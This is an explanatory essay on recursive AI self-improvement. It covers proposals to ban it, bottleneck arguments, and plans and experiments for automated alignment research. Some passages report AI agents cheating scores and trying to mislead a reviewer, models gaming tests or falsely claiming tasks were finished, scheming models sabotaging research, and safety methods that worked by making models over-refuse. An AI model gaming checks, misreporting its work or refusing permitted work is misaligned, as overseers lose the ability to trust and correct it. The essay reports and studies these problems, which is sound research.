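The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, wants governments to press AI companies to limit their use of RSI immediately, "until the research to make it safe has been done". Its policy director, Mark Brakel (2026), made the call on 28 September in *We must pressure AI companies*, endorsing a demand by Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief. This could allow RSI later, but somebody would have to decide which research was sufficient, a question that Conitzer's group could not settle.

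Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, gives speed as his main reason. He told the Associated Press, in a report the Los Angeles Times carried, that AI works much faster than people, so the process accelerates as AI does more of it. In the institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he adds that people would lose the ability to monitor, understand or control systems that build their own successors. He wants Anthropic to stop pursuing recursive self-improvement immediately and to push for a law that binds its competitors too.

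Aguirre attributes the prediction about lost control to "most experts" without citing a survey. In a 2022 poll of machine-learning researchers on a different question, the typical respondent put the chance of human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, or 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI. These figures are alarming, but they don't show a consensus that control would fail.

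Jacob Coxon brought the view its largest audience. He resigned from Anthropic in early September after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. In a post on X, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people. In his view, Anthropic's staff understand the danger but feel they must build it first because they think no rival would be as responsible (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, 2026). Coxon called this reasoning a "hubristic gamble" (NDTV Profit, *'Gambling With Our Lives'*, 2026). He suggested that avoiding a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities (Nairametrics, *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’*, 2026).

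Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still has equity in OpenAI. Giving up those shares makes his sincerity easy to believe. But he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead. His warning is about what competitive pressure will do later, and he had worked at Anthropic for only four months.

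Two senior colleagues supported much of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that the company doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said that researchers only have methods that nudge AI towards better behaviour. Both stayed at the company, even though they largely agreed with him about the danger.

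### Leaving the field to others

Scott Alexander's objection to stopping unilaterally starts from that disagreement. He supports a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen, in which case much depends on whether the companies that build superintelligence employ people who take alignment seriously. If careful companies stop and careful employees resign, only careless ones remain. The fallback is for careful developers to continue without a pause, and he thinks a really good version of it would work more than 90% of the time. He puts the overall chance of doom at 25%.

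thezvi considers the need for a fallback Alexander's strongest point, but replies that a few resignations are very different from a complete exodus. They raise the alarm, and may help even if no pause follows. He also rejects the idea that a harmful act becomes acceptable because someone else would do it anyway.

Other opponents of the loop want to stop everyone from starting it. Andrea Miotti of the nonprofit ControlAI argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that superintelligence threatens every country no matter who builds it, so a US ban has to come with international agreements and deterrence. Brakel wants governments to invest in hardware that could verify a deal between the United States and China. No such deal exists yet. Conitzer's game theory suggests that the incentive to go ahead depends on how large and widely shared the risk is.

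Miotti's point is persuasive if nobody can control superintelligence, but weaker if some developers are much more likely to succeed than others, as Alexander's figures imply. Coxon and Alexander could agree on every fact about the race and still disagree on this point, because Coxon thinks neither of his former employers is acting responsibly.

A similar objection is that defenders may need stronger AI than they have now. Miotti replies that ControlAI's draft bill would ban only superintelligence and let other AI development for defence continue. Defenders could then still use current models to find and repair security holes, which Conitzer also mentions as a benefit. But they would be less protected against AI from someone secretly breaking the ban, so Miotti's reply depends on how well the ban is enforced.

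### Where a ban would begin

A ban also has to forbid something identifiable. AI has helped write the code for its successors for years, and there was no obvious moment when this became RSI. Conitzer ran into this problem when, as an ordinary user, he asked an AI to train a language model from scratch. It did so from a single prompt, then tested ways to improve the result. The new model was far weaker than the one that made it, and hardly anyone would want to outlaw this.

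He answers that people can make the starting point precise by defining a red line. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, is an attempt to define one. It would halt AI's capacity to develop new AI "instead of humans", according to the sponsors' press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that the act would pause advanced development of systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process is working.

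The number is easy to apply, but it measures the size of a training run, not how much of the research AI did. It would cover a large model that people designed without AI, and miss a closed loop that improved smaller models through better software. The phrase "instead of humans" is closer to the worry but much harder to enforce. At Anthropic, Claude already leads about a quarter of the research under human supervision, and a court would have to decide whether that counts. A compulsory wait before a new model may work on its successor avoids this difficulty, because it applies to every new frontier model however much of the work AI did. However, Aguirre wants to stop the loop, and a wait would only slow it.

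## The view that the loop is too weak to run away, and the measurements

People who want to slow or stop recursive self-improvement (RSI) believe the loop could become very fast. Sceptics accept that AI helps to build its successors, but they expect limited computing power, slow experiments and the need for human judgement to keep the loop slow. Generations would then stay far enough apart for developers to test each model and correct its faults in the usual way.

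An older blog essay, *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, gives the most general reason to doubt that the loop will run away: in billions of years of Earth's history, every self-reinforcing process has reached some limit before it spiralled completely out of control. The essay concedes that AI could be the first exception. A limit could also come too late to prevent serious harm, just as an epidemic always ends but may infect many people first. The sceptics therefore have to show which limits AI research will run into, and how soon.

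### Bottlenecks

The parts of a process that don't get faster limit how much the whole process can speed up, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Suppose AI does 80% of the work in a research project ten times as fast as people did, and the other 20% takes as long as before. The project then takes 28% of the original time, so it is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the AI did its share instantly, the project would be only five times as fast.

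Anthropic reports in *When AI Builds Itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that human review of the code became a new bottleneck. Its staff also have far more ideas and half-built tools than they can pursue. The company says progress might stall, for instance because the judgement of a great researcher may not come from more data and computing power. It considers a stall unlikely because every ability it can measure has kept improving so far.

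The usual reply to Amdahl's law is that the share of the work AI doesn't do can shrink. If AI does 90% of the work, the maximum speed-up is tenfold. At 99% it is a hundredfold, and at 99.9% a thousandfold. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* describes a January report by the Centre for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. The report traces the same progression and warns that rapid progress could soon overcome the remaining bottlenecks. That depends on whether AI can learn to do the last few per cent of the work.

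The limit on computing power is harder to dismiss. Newer models need more of it than their predecessors despite gains in efficiency, so progress has to wait for new data centres. Experiments also need computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. An AI researcher that thinks of ten times as many experiments may have to wait for chips to run them.

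Helen Toner, CSET's interim director, adds that customers compete with research for the same chips, according to the Hindustan Times. A popular product can slow the loop, but only for a while, because the customers' money also pays for the next data centre. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a second, slower feedback loop that already operates inside AI companies.

### Does the loop need good ideas?

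Researchers have tried for years to get AI models to train and improve new ones. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Los Angeles Times that these efforts have brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps.

One of Karpathy's experiments shows what such improvements look like. He had spent months reducing the time it took to train Nanochat, a small chatbot, to just over two hours. In March 2026 he handed the job to an AI agent. Within a week, without his intervention, the agent cut the time to one hour and 39 minutes, 18% less than his best result. For example, it chose better starting values for the training run. The Hindustan Times reports that Karpathy called none of the changes particularly novel, though he had missed them all.

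Improvements like these may run out. METR set six AI models to work on a similar exercise, in which people had already sped up the training of a small model about 30-fold. At that point, people needed roughly 16 hours of work for each further 1% improvement, a figure METR calls very uncertain, and AI agents had made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples and so far reaches only the low ones. If the robot's reach stays the same, it stops being useful once those are picked. But the next generation of agents may reach higher, which is what the loop is supposed to achieve.

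Anthropic replies that AI rarely advances through great ideas. New paradigms arrive years apart, and in between, researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, likewise attributes past efficiency gains largely to many small changes that add up. If this is right, a loop without much creativity could still run quickly, at least until the small changes are used up.

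AI's judgement also seems to be improving, although the evidence is thin. Anthropic picked out 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn during a session with Claude. It showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared each answer with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. But in 127 other cases, when the researcher had made a strong move, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time, so they are still a long way from replacing a researcher who is doing well.

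### A simple model of the feedback

A simpler version of the model in the September paper by Chan, Winter and colleagues shows how much the value of *r* matters over several doublings.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed amount of computing power. Let *r* be the number of times software quality doubles whenever cumulative research effort doubles. (This is the paper's ratio in the simple case where twice as many researchers do twice as much work.) Each doubling of software quality then requires 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. It also has twice as much AI labour available. So the time that each doubling takes, compared with the previous one, is

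2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

At *r* = 0.7 each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the last. At *r* = 1.2 it takes about 0.89 times as long. The difference looks small, but it compounds. If the first doubling takes six months, the later ones go as follows:

| *r* | 5th doubling | 10th doubling | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 20 months | 87 months | 27 years |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
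| 1.2 | 3.8 months | 2.1 months | just over 3 years |

At *r* = 1.2 the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit into about 55 months, which does not happen in any real process. Genewein and colleagues note that such growth normally meets friction long before it becomes infinite and then levels off in an S-shaped curve. They also say nobody knows where the friction would begin for automated AI research.

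The model treats *r* as constant, although the easiest improvements probably come first. Like the calculation by Chan and colleagues, it ignores the time and computing power that experiments and training runs need. It also assumes that people or AI systems can always divide up the work, but a thousand agents can't finish ten experiments any sooner than one agent can if each experiment depends on the result of the last. The economist Phil Trammell argues in an Epoch AI report, cited by *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), that limits on parallel work could delay runaway growth even after AI has automated research.

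Better algorithms may also need bigger computers. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that past algorithmic progress helped large training runs much more than small ones. If that holds in general, improvements found on a fixed stock of chips might eventually add very little. But they also raise the possibility that researchers found algorithms suited to large runs because companies were planning large runs, and might look for different ones if computing power were fixed.

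Most of these omissions make the model overestimate speed. Leaving out the growth of computing power has the opposite effect, because companies are still buying chips as fast as they can.

### What value does *r* have?

Much of the recent debate goes back to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. They ask whether systems that fully automate AI research would set off a runaway loop, and note that sceptics often cite hardware as the limit. The estimates by Ho and Whitfill that the September paper used lean towards acceleration, but their ranges are very wide.

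Cunningham and colleagues use a lower value of about 1, which is on the boundary. They calculate it by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. One study found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability in pretraining falls to a third each year. Research staff and experimental computing have also each grown about threefold a year, so the ratio is about 1.

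But that paper also lists other estimates of software progress, including one from a study that covers the whole process of building a model and finds a tenfold gain per year. With the same growth in research effort, *r* would be about 2.1. Current data are not enough to distinguish these possibilities, and the estimates may differ partly because they cover different years.

Another problem with the sceptics' conclusion is that a loop too weak to run away can still be fast, because full automation would give research a large push at the start. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion*, a blog essay, describes a technical note whose model sets *r* at only 0.7 and holds computing power fixed, yet still produces 3.5 years' worth of progress in the first year after full automation.

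The simple model reproduces this. If automation cuts the first doubling of software quality to one month and *r* is 0.7, each later doubling takes longer, but quality still doubles about five and a half times in the first year. Without automation, if software efficiency triples each year, the same progress would take three and a half years. The one-month start is only an assumption, but under it a developer that needs months to test a model would struggle badly to keep up during that first year, even though the loop was already slowing down.

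### How strong the loop is now

The value of *r* matters most once AI does all the research, which it doesn't yet, so Cunningham and colleagues also estimate the strength of the partly automated loop. They ask whether "self-sustaining acceleration" is possible, meaning that AI could keep accelerating its own progress without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs.

The loop has three links. More research produces more efficient software, more efficient software produces more capable models, and more capable models produce more research. Each link has a number that measures how strongly the second quantity responds to the first. If the product of the three numbers is greater than 1, an improvement is larger after one trip around the loop than it was at the start.

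They set the first link at 1, as above. For the second, they measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and find that tripling software efficiency adds about 7 points. The third link is almost unknown, so they calculate how strong it would have to be. Acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by at least 15%.

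They then make a rough estimate of the actual effect. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. In a survey this year, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI sped up their work about fourfold. A fourfold speed-up over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded, which is below the threshold. They think the survey figure is very likely too high, which strengthens their conclusion that acceleration is not self-sustaining at present.

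This is probably the best public estimate, but it is sensitive to its assumptions. With the tenfold figure for annual software progress, the threshold would drop to about 7%, and 9% would be enough. If the true speed-up was twofold, each point would add only about 4%, which is below both thresholds. The estimate is also an average over 16 points, and the paper predicts that each point will matter more as models improve, much as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The latest point may therefore be worth a good deal more than the average.

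Two METR staff members who co-wrote the paper call the calibration "very loose" in a note published by METR (2026). They list several bottlenecks that could make an acceleration fizzle out, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They also cannot rule out an acceleration that is both long and rapid.

The paper also describes a middle course between a runaway and a stall, which it calls a growth spurt. Suppose two steps each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that step free, training costs fall only by half, and then progress stops. The same thing happens when an improvement has a natural ceiling. Code that already uses half of a chip's potential, for example, can become at most twice as fast.

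A loop might also accelerate only in skills that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automating AI research would not be sufficient for superintelligence, and Cunningham and colleagues similarly think narrow acceleration is more likely than broad in the near term. This is a serious objection to the idea that AI would soon outdo people at everything. It is less reassuring about safety, because breaking into a computer system is also easy to check, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July didn't need broad skills to do so.

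### What the companies count

The companies' own figures for AI's contribution look dramatic, but most measure activity. OpenAI, for instance, reports that its research organisation's agents run for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of running time as a workday. Time an agent spends on a hopeless approach counts as much as time it spends finding an important bug.

Spending has a similar problem. By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of AI per day at customer prices. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, estimates from the company's chart that the figure was about $50 in April and $150 in June. He guesses that the jump in late July came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. That would fit the loop quite well, since a better model immediately attracts more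 use, but the chart doesn't measure how much more research got done.

OpenAI had an AI classifier judge the outcomes of its researchers' tasks, and the success rate generally rose between January and July. But people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks under human direction. It also says that overall progress will probably not keep pace with these metrics, and it expects the tasks that are hardest to automate, and perhaps computing power, to become the main bottlenecks.

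Anthropic reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the research and development on its models, and puts the February figure at under 1%. By the definition in the Los Angeles Times, leading is close to step 4 on Epoch AI's scale. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the result depends on how well Claude judges its own work.

Claude's share of the work also doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If Claude did that 26% instantly and gave no other help, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect may be greater because Claude helps with much of the rest, or smaller because supervision takes time and Claude may be leading the less important tasks.

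The figures tend to become smaller as they come closer to real research:

- In a test where the model has to make a small training program run faster, Claude Mythos Preview achieved a speed-up of about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that nobody should read this as a speed-up of real training.
- Code per engineer rose eightfold, which Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.
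- The fourfold speed-up in the staff survey is the median answer of 130 people in March 2026. Anthropic itself expects that the true figure was somewhat lower, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points to research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.
- In METR's own survey of technical workers, people reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

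These measurements cover different people and tasks, so their order alone proves nothing. But it is consistent with Amdahl's law, under which a huge gain on one task produces only a modest gain in the whole process.

Another of OpenAI's figures is more persuasive than the surveys because it reflects a decision to use chips for agents that could have run experiments instead. Cunningham and colleagues quote the company's statement in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI evidently thinks the agents are worth giving up that computing. But it didn't say how small the share had been at the start.

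The data needed to settle whether the loop is too weak to run away is mostly missing. Sarma and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, found in October that frontier developers do not systematically report how much of their research AI does, how much computing power goes to experiments directed by AI, or how many improvements trace back to ideas from AI. The last measure is the most useful, because it would help distinguish AI that contributes new ideas from AI that only speeds up existing work. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the same information, along with figures on spending on staff, experiments and AI labour. Even partial disclosures are still newsworthy, and Perrigo (2026), in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, presents a report on the companies' work towards self-improving AI as a rare look inside.

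### From today's speed to tomorrow's

The sceptics are probably right that the loop is too weak to run away at present. AI does many research tasks several times faster than people, but the research process as a whole has sped up by less, and there is no good public evidence that the acceleration already sustains itself. When each generation of models takes months and people still choose the research, developers have time, if they choose to use it, to test a model before it does much work on its successor.

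It is much harder to conclude from this that the loop will stay slow. In August 2025, METR asked forecasters whether growth in effective computing power, which combines more chips with better software, would triple in speed by 2029. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts gave this a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, gave it 8%. Both groups thought it unlikely, but few engineers would ignore even an 8% chance of losing the ability to test their product. The forecasts are also more than a year old, and AI's share of the work has grown a great deal since.

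Waiting for full automation as the warning sign would be a mistake. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR objected that the company's argument overlooked that research could accelerate substantially before AI could do all of it. Anthropic has admitted that it didn't foresee past accelerations, so it can't count on having time to build safeguards after the loop speeds up.

Some of the bottlenecks are also safeguards. Human review of code slows Anthropic down, but it is also one way people find out what the models are doing. A company that wants to move faster has every reason to cut back on human review, and each cut speeds up the loop and leaves people knowing less about it. Anthropic has already introduced an automated reviewer, a version of Claude that checks proposed changes before they enter the company's code. Anthropic tested it on old changes and found that it would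 have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the Claude website.

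## The view that each generation can help secure the next, and the evidence

Supporters of automated alignment research want AI to do much of the research that keeps each new model aligned, in addition to reviewing code.

OpenAI made the idea prominent in 2023 with its superalignment programme, which aimed to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability. The company dissolved the team in 2024 but kept the goal. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether models that already help develop their successors could help alignment researchers in the same way. In a later post, Anthropic writes that it might want Claude to align its stronger successors directly, once Claude is better than the best human alignment researchers.

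### The plan, step by step

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, describe the plan before they criticise it:

1. A developer builds agents that can do practical alignment work, such as writing code, running experiments and designing tests. It confirms that they are not scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.
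2. Many copies of these agents work with human researchers on how to align a slightly stronger successor.
3. Together they turn the findings into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the successor is not scheming.
4. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys the successor, which joins the research workforce and helps to assess the model after it.

The cycle then repeats, and people hand over a larger share of the research each time. Proponents hope that if each successor is only slightly more capable than its predecessor, the predecessor will be able to do the research needed to align the successor.

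The first step sets a fairly low bar, because a model that sometimes cheats on a test isn't scheming in this sense. An agent can therefore pass and still do unreliable research. The third step is harder than it looks, because the assessment must show both that the successor isn't scheming and that people can judge its research well enough to assess the generation after it. An honest model could fail the second condition because its work is too hard to check.

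The plan also has to work many times in a row. If one assessment in a hundred wrongly cleared a scheming model, the chance of at least one such error in 20 generations would be about 18%.

### Carlsmith's argument

In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares two feedback loops. In one, AI makes AI more capable. In the other, AI makes people better at handling capable AI safely. The best argument for the plan is that if the first loop speeds up while safety research still depends on slow and scarce human experts, the experts will probably run out of time.

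Carlsmith's goal is an AI system that safely does every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He calls it an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), following a 2022 proposal by Jan Leike, who later co-led OpenAI's superalignment team. Building such a system should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, since anyone who could build the superintelligence could also build the MVP. Once built, the MVP would speed up the rest of the work. The plan should therefore succeed wherever people could have succeeded alone, and perhaps in some cases where they would have failed.

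This comparison doesn't show whether the system would arrive early enough. Carlsmith expects that any AI able to escape human control could also do top-level alignment research, so there would probably be some period when people could use AI for that research and still control it. But nobody knows how long that period would last, and a fast loop would shorten it.

The plan avoids Conitzer's objection about the last piece of human alignment work if people keep reading the research and step in when they find a problem. Much then depends on whether they can tell good research from bad. Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it:

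- In some work a number goes up or down, such as the rate at which a model cheats.
- In ordinary science, people design experiments, interpret the results and test predictions. This takes judgement, but biologists and physicists have a good record of reaching agreement.
- In conceptual research, people can only think and argue. Philosophy is like this, and so is the question of whether a safety case has overlooked a way for the model to fail. Here the human record is much weaker.

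He would automate the experimental work first. Researchers can run experiments on AI models at computer speed and look inside them. The automated researchers could then study how to evaluate conceptual work. For example, they could slip subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and measure whether AI assistance helps people find mistakes they had missed. They could also keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reproduce those results with the model's help. In both cases the experimenters know the right answer, so they can tell which kinds of assistance work.

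People can evaluate the researcher as well as the research. A reader who can't follow a string theory textbook may still trust it because of who wrote and reviewed it. That kind of evidence is harder to get for AI. A manager usually has good reason to believe that a human colleague is honestly trying to do good work, but less reason to believe it of a new model.

A scheming model would make all of this harder, because it could sabotage its research or hold back its best ideas. Carlsmith sees three ways developers could still succeed: the earliest models good enough for the work may not scheme, developers may detect and prevent scheming, or they may get useful research out of schemers by checking everything very strictly. He finds the last option frightening and thinks developers who seem headed for it should first look for another plan.

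Companies have commercial reasons to solve part of the problem, because they want AI to do biology and business strategy and need to know when its answers are good. Carlsmith takes some comfort from this but points out that the solutions may come too late. Mistakes are also more serious in alignment, because a company can repeat a failed training run but may not get a second chance after a mistaken safety case.

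Carlsmith has since left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in his conclusion. However, while he thinks there is "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely, he also calls restraint in developing more capable AI extremely important, because a frantic effort in the middle of an intelligence explosion would be very dangerous.

### Anthropic's experiment

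On 28 August 2026, Anthropic published a test of the second step of the plan. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the job of retraining small open models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, so that they would misbehave less. The agents worked on ten failures, one at a time. For each failure the researchers kept back a test that the agents never saw:

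| Failure | What the model does wrong | Test kept from the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Users who keep pressing a false premise |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | An unfamiliar family of disguises |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it processes | Tasks in which the model uses tools |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | New text-based games |
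| Deception | States what it knows to be false when under pressure | New incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | Checking summaries |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Scenes with two people in new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | Cases under a different regulation |
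| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for what the user wants | Games that set rewards against ethics |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Science questions |

Four agents first surveyed the published research on a failure. Five others then searched for a remedy in parallel. Each read the survey and the others' results, chose a method, and wrote a short paper about it before testing it. Another copy of Claude read the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model. If the code passed, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours.

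The score was the share of the gap to perfection that a method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

A method that raised a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closed half the gap to 1.0. Each failure had three to five tests, and the agents had to maximise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each test. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would therefore score zero, although its ordinary average would be 53%.

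The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% of the gap. On all ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on the test the agents hadn't seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The tests had to be varied. When the agents trained against only one test of prompt injection, they closed 71% of the gap on that test but only 2% on another, and the model became worse on a third.

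The last check used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents new situations to provoke misbehaviour and another scores the worst moment of each conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. The methods lowered this score for almost every failure, but by very different amounts. It fell from 8.7 to 2.1 for prompt injection, but only from 7.5 to 5.7 for deception. The deception method therefore closed about 28% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with more than 80% of the gap on the ordinary tests. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but the method evidently worked much less well in new situations. A method from the middle of the agents' ranking did as well in the audit as the winner.

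### What it cost in general ability

A model can become safer by becoming less useful, so the researchers also tested general knowledge, school mathematics and the ability to follow instructions. Knowledge scores held steady or improved with eight of the ten winning methods, and mathematics scores with seven. Instruction-following got worse with all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases.

These methods still passed because the tests were small. The check would reject a method only if its score dropped by more than roughly 11 to 13 points, so it could rule out a collapse but not a moderate loss. Ten declines out of ten are hard to attribute to chance. Anthropic overstates the result when it says that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". A revised version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), says more cautiously that the fixes "largely"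 preserved capabilities.

In a separate run, 12 agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of harm at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. Their best acceptable version scored 21.6 out of 100. Another scored 48.0, but the researchers' checks rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. Of the 73 rejected versions, 69 had this problem. The researchers had foreseen it and added a check for it. Without that check, the highest score would have gone to a model that was safer largely because it was less willing to help.

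### The comparison with human researchers

Anthropic also recruited 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety, all of whom had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten failures and had up to eight hours for each. The researchers turned every proposal into code and scored it the same way as Claude's. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

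Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't treat this as a direct contest. The people submitted a written idea and never saw a result, while the agents could learn from every score. Claude's figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the best of many noisy measurements is partly luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and each measurement was typically off by 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high. The human participants also may not have been the strongest researchers available.

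The most striking comparison in Anthropic's summary needs similar care because it uses an average for the human researchers. On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap, while six people's proposals closed an average of 20%. By Anthropic's own account, Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human one. Both relied on the same central idea, training the model to give the same answer under pressure that it gives without pressure.

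The result is still useful because an agent used about $4 of computing per hour, while the human researchers earned $150. Chen, Wen and Kirchner suggest having people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. Claude didn't seem to need people for the search, since agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

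### A weaker model aligns a stronger one

The test closest to the plan used Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

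This is encouraging, but the early version had already had some training in good behaviour. Sonnet also spent the 60 hours improving the same kind of audit score that Anthropic then reported, so the reported score probably overstates how well it did. The two models were also close in ability, only 2 points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the result provides little evidence about a large jump between generations.

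A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but eight tried to mislead the reviewer that had to approve their plans. None of the winning methods came from cheating. The researchers warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a model more intent on a high score might try harder.

They also didn't test whether the improvements survive the extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks that a real frontier model would go through. Anthropic has released the code, but no independent replication seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

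### Research that is hard to check

Anthropic's agents had a score to improve, but much alignment work has none. Bowkis and colleagues argue that in such work, even honest agents could convince a developer that a dangerous model is safe. They set aside sabotage by scheming models. They also set aside the case in which nobody finds a way to align the successor, because the developer would at least know about that.

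The paper distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A mathematical proof is crisp because experts agree on what counts as correct. Recognising a bus in a photograph is fuzzy because nobody can write down exact criteria, but people are good at it and can easily check the answers. The problem lies with hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which the paper defines as "tasks without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed".

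Alignment has many of these because developers can't safely give a very powerful model a real chance to cause a catastrophe and see whether it does. Researchers instead run honesty tests, study small models that they have deliberately misaligned, and look for warning signs inside the network. They then have to judge how much the results apply to the powerful model.

Scientists often get such judgements wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, an idea physicists abandoned after experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity. They could correct the mistake because they could keep testing, but an overconfident safety assessment could lead to the release of a misaligned model before anyone found the error. Like the argument from a single attempt, this worry is most serious for a model that could overpower people.

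Human researchers make undetected errors too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why AI's errors may be harder to spot:

- Developers train AI on human approval, so its remaining errors tend to be the ones that people overlook.
- AI makes mistakes that people wouldn't make and so don't look for. An agent might give a test file a name that tells the model it is being tested for scheming.
- Copies of a model share their training, so they tend to go wrong in the same way.
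- Agents can produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry and lose track of how the results depend on one another.
- Methods for aligning superintelligence may rest on arguments that no human can follow.

These are mostly predictions, with uneven support. The point about shared training fits Anthropic's experiment, in which 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy used the same published technique. Starting five agents from five different human ideas gave the search more variety at first, but the added variety disappeared within about 20 methods.

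There is also evidence that models misrepresent their work when a task is too hard. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples that it had finished. But these counts include only the cases researchers detected, so they are little help in estimating how many errors reviewers miss. The worry about incomprehensible arguments concerns systems that don't exist yet.

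### How sound results can add up to a false assessment

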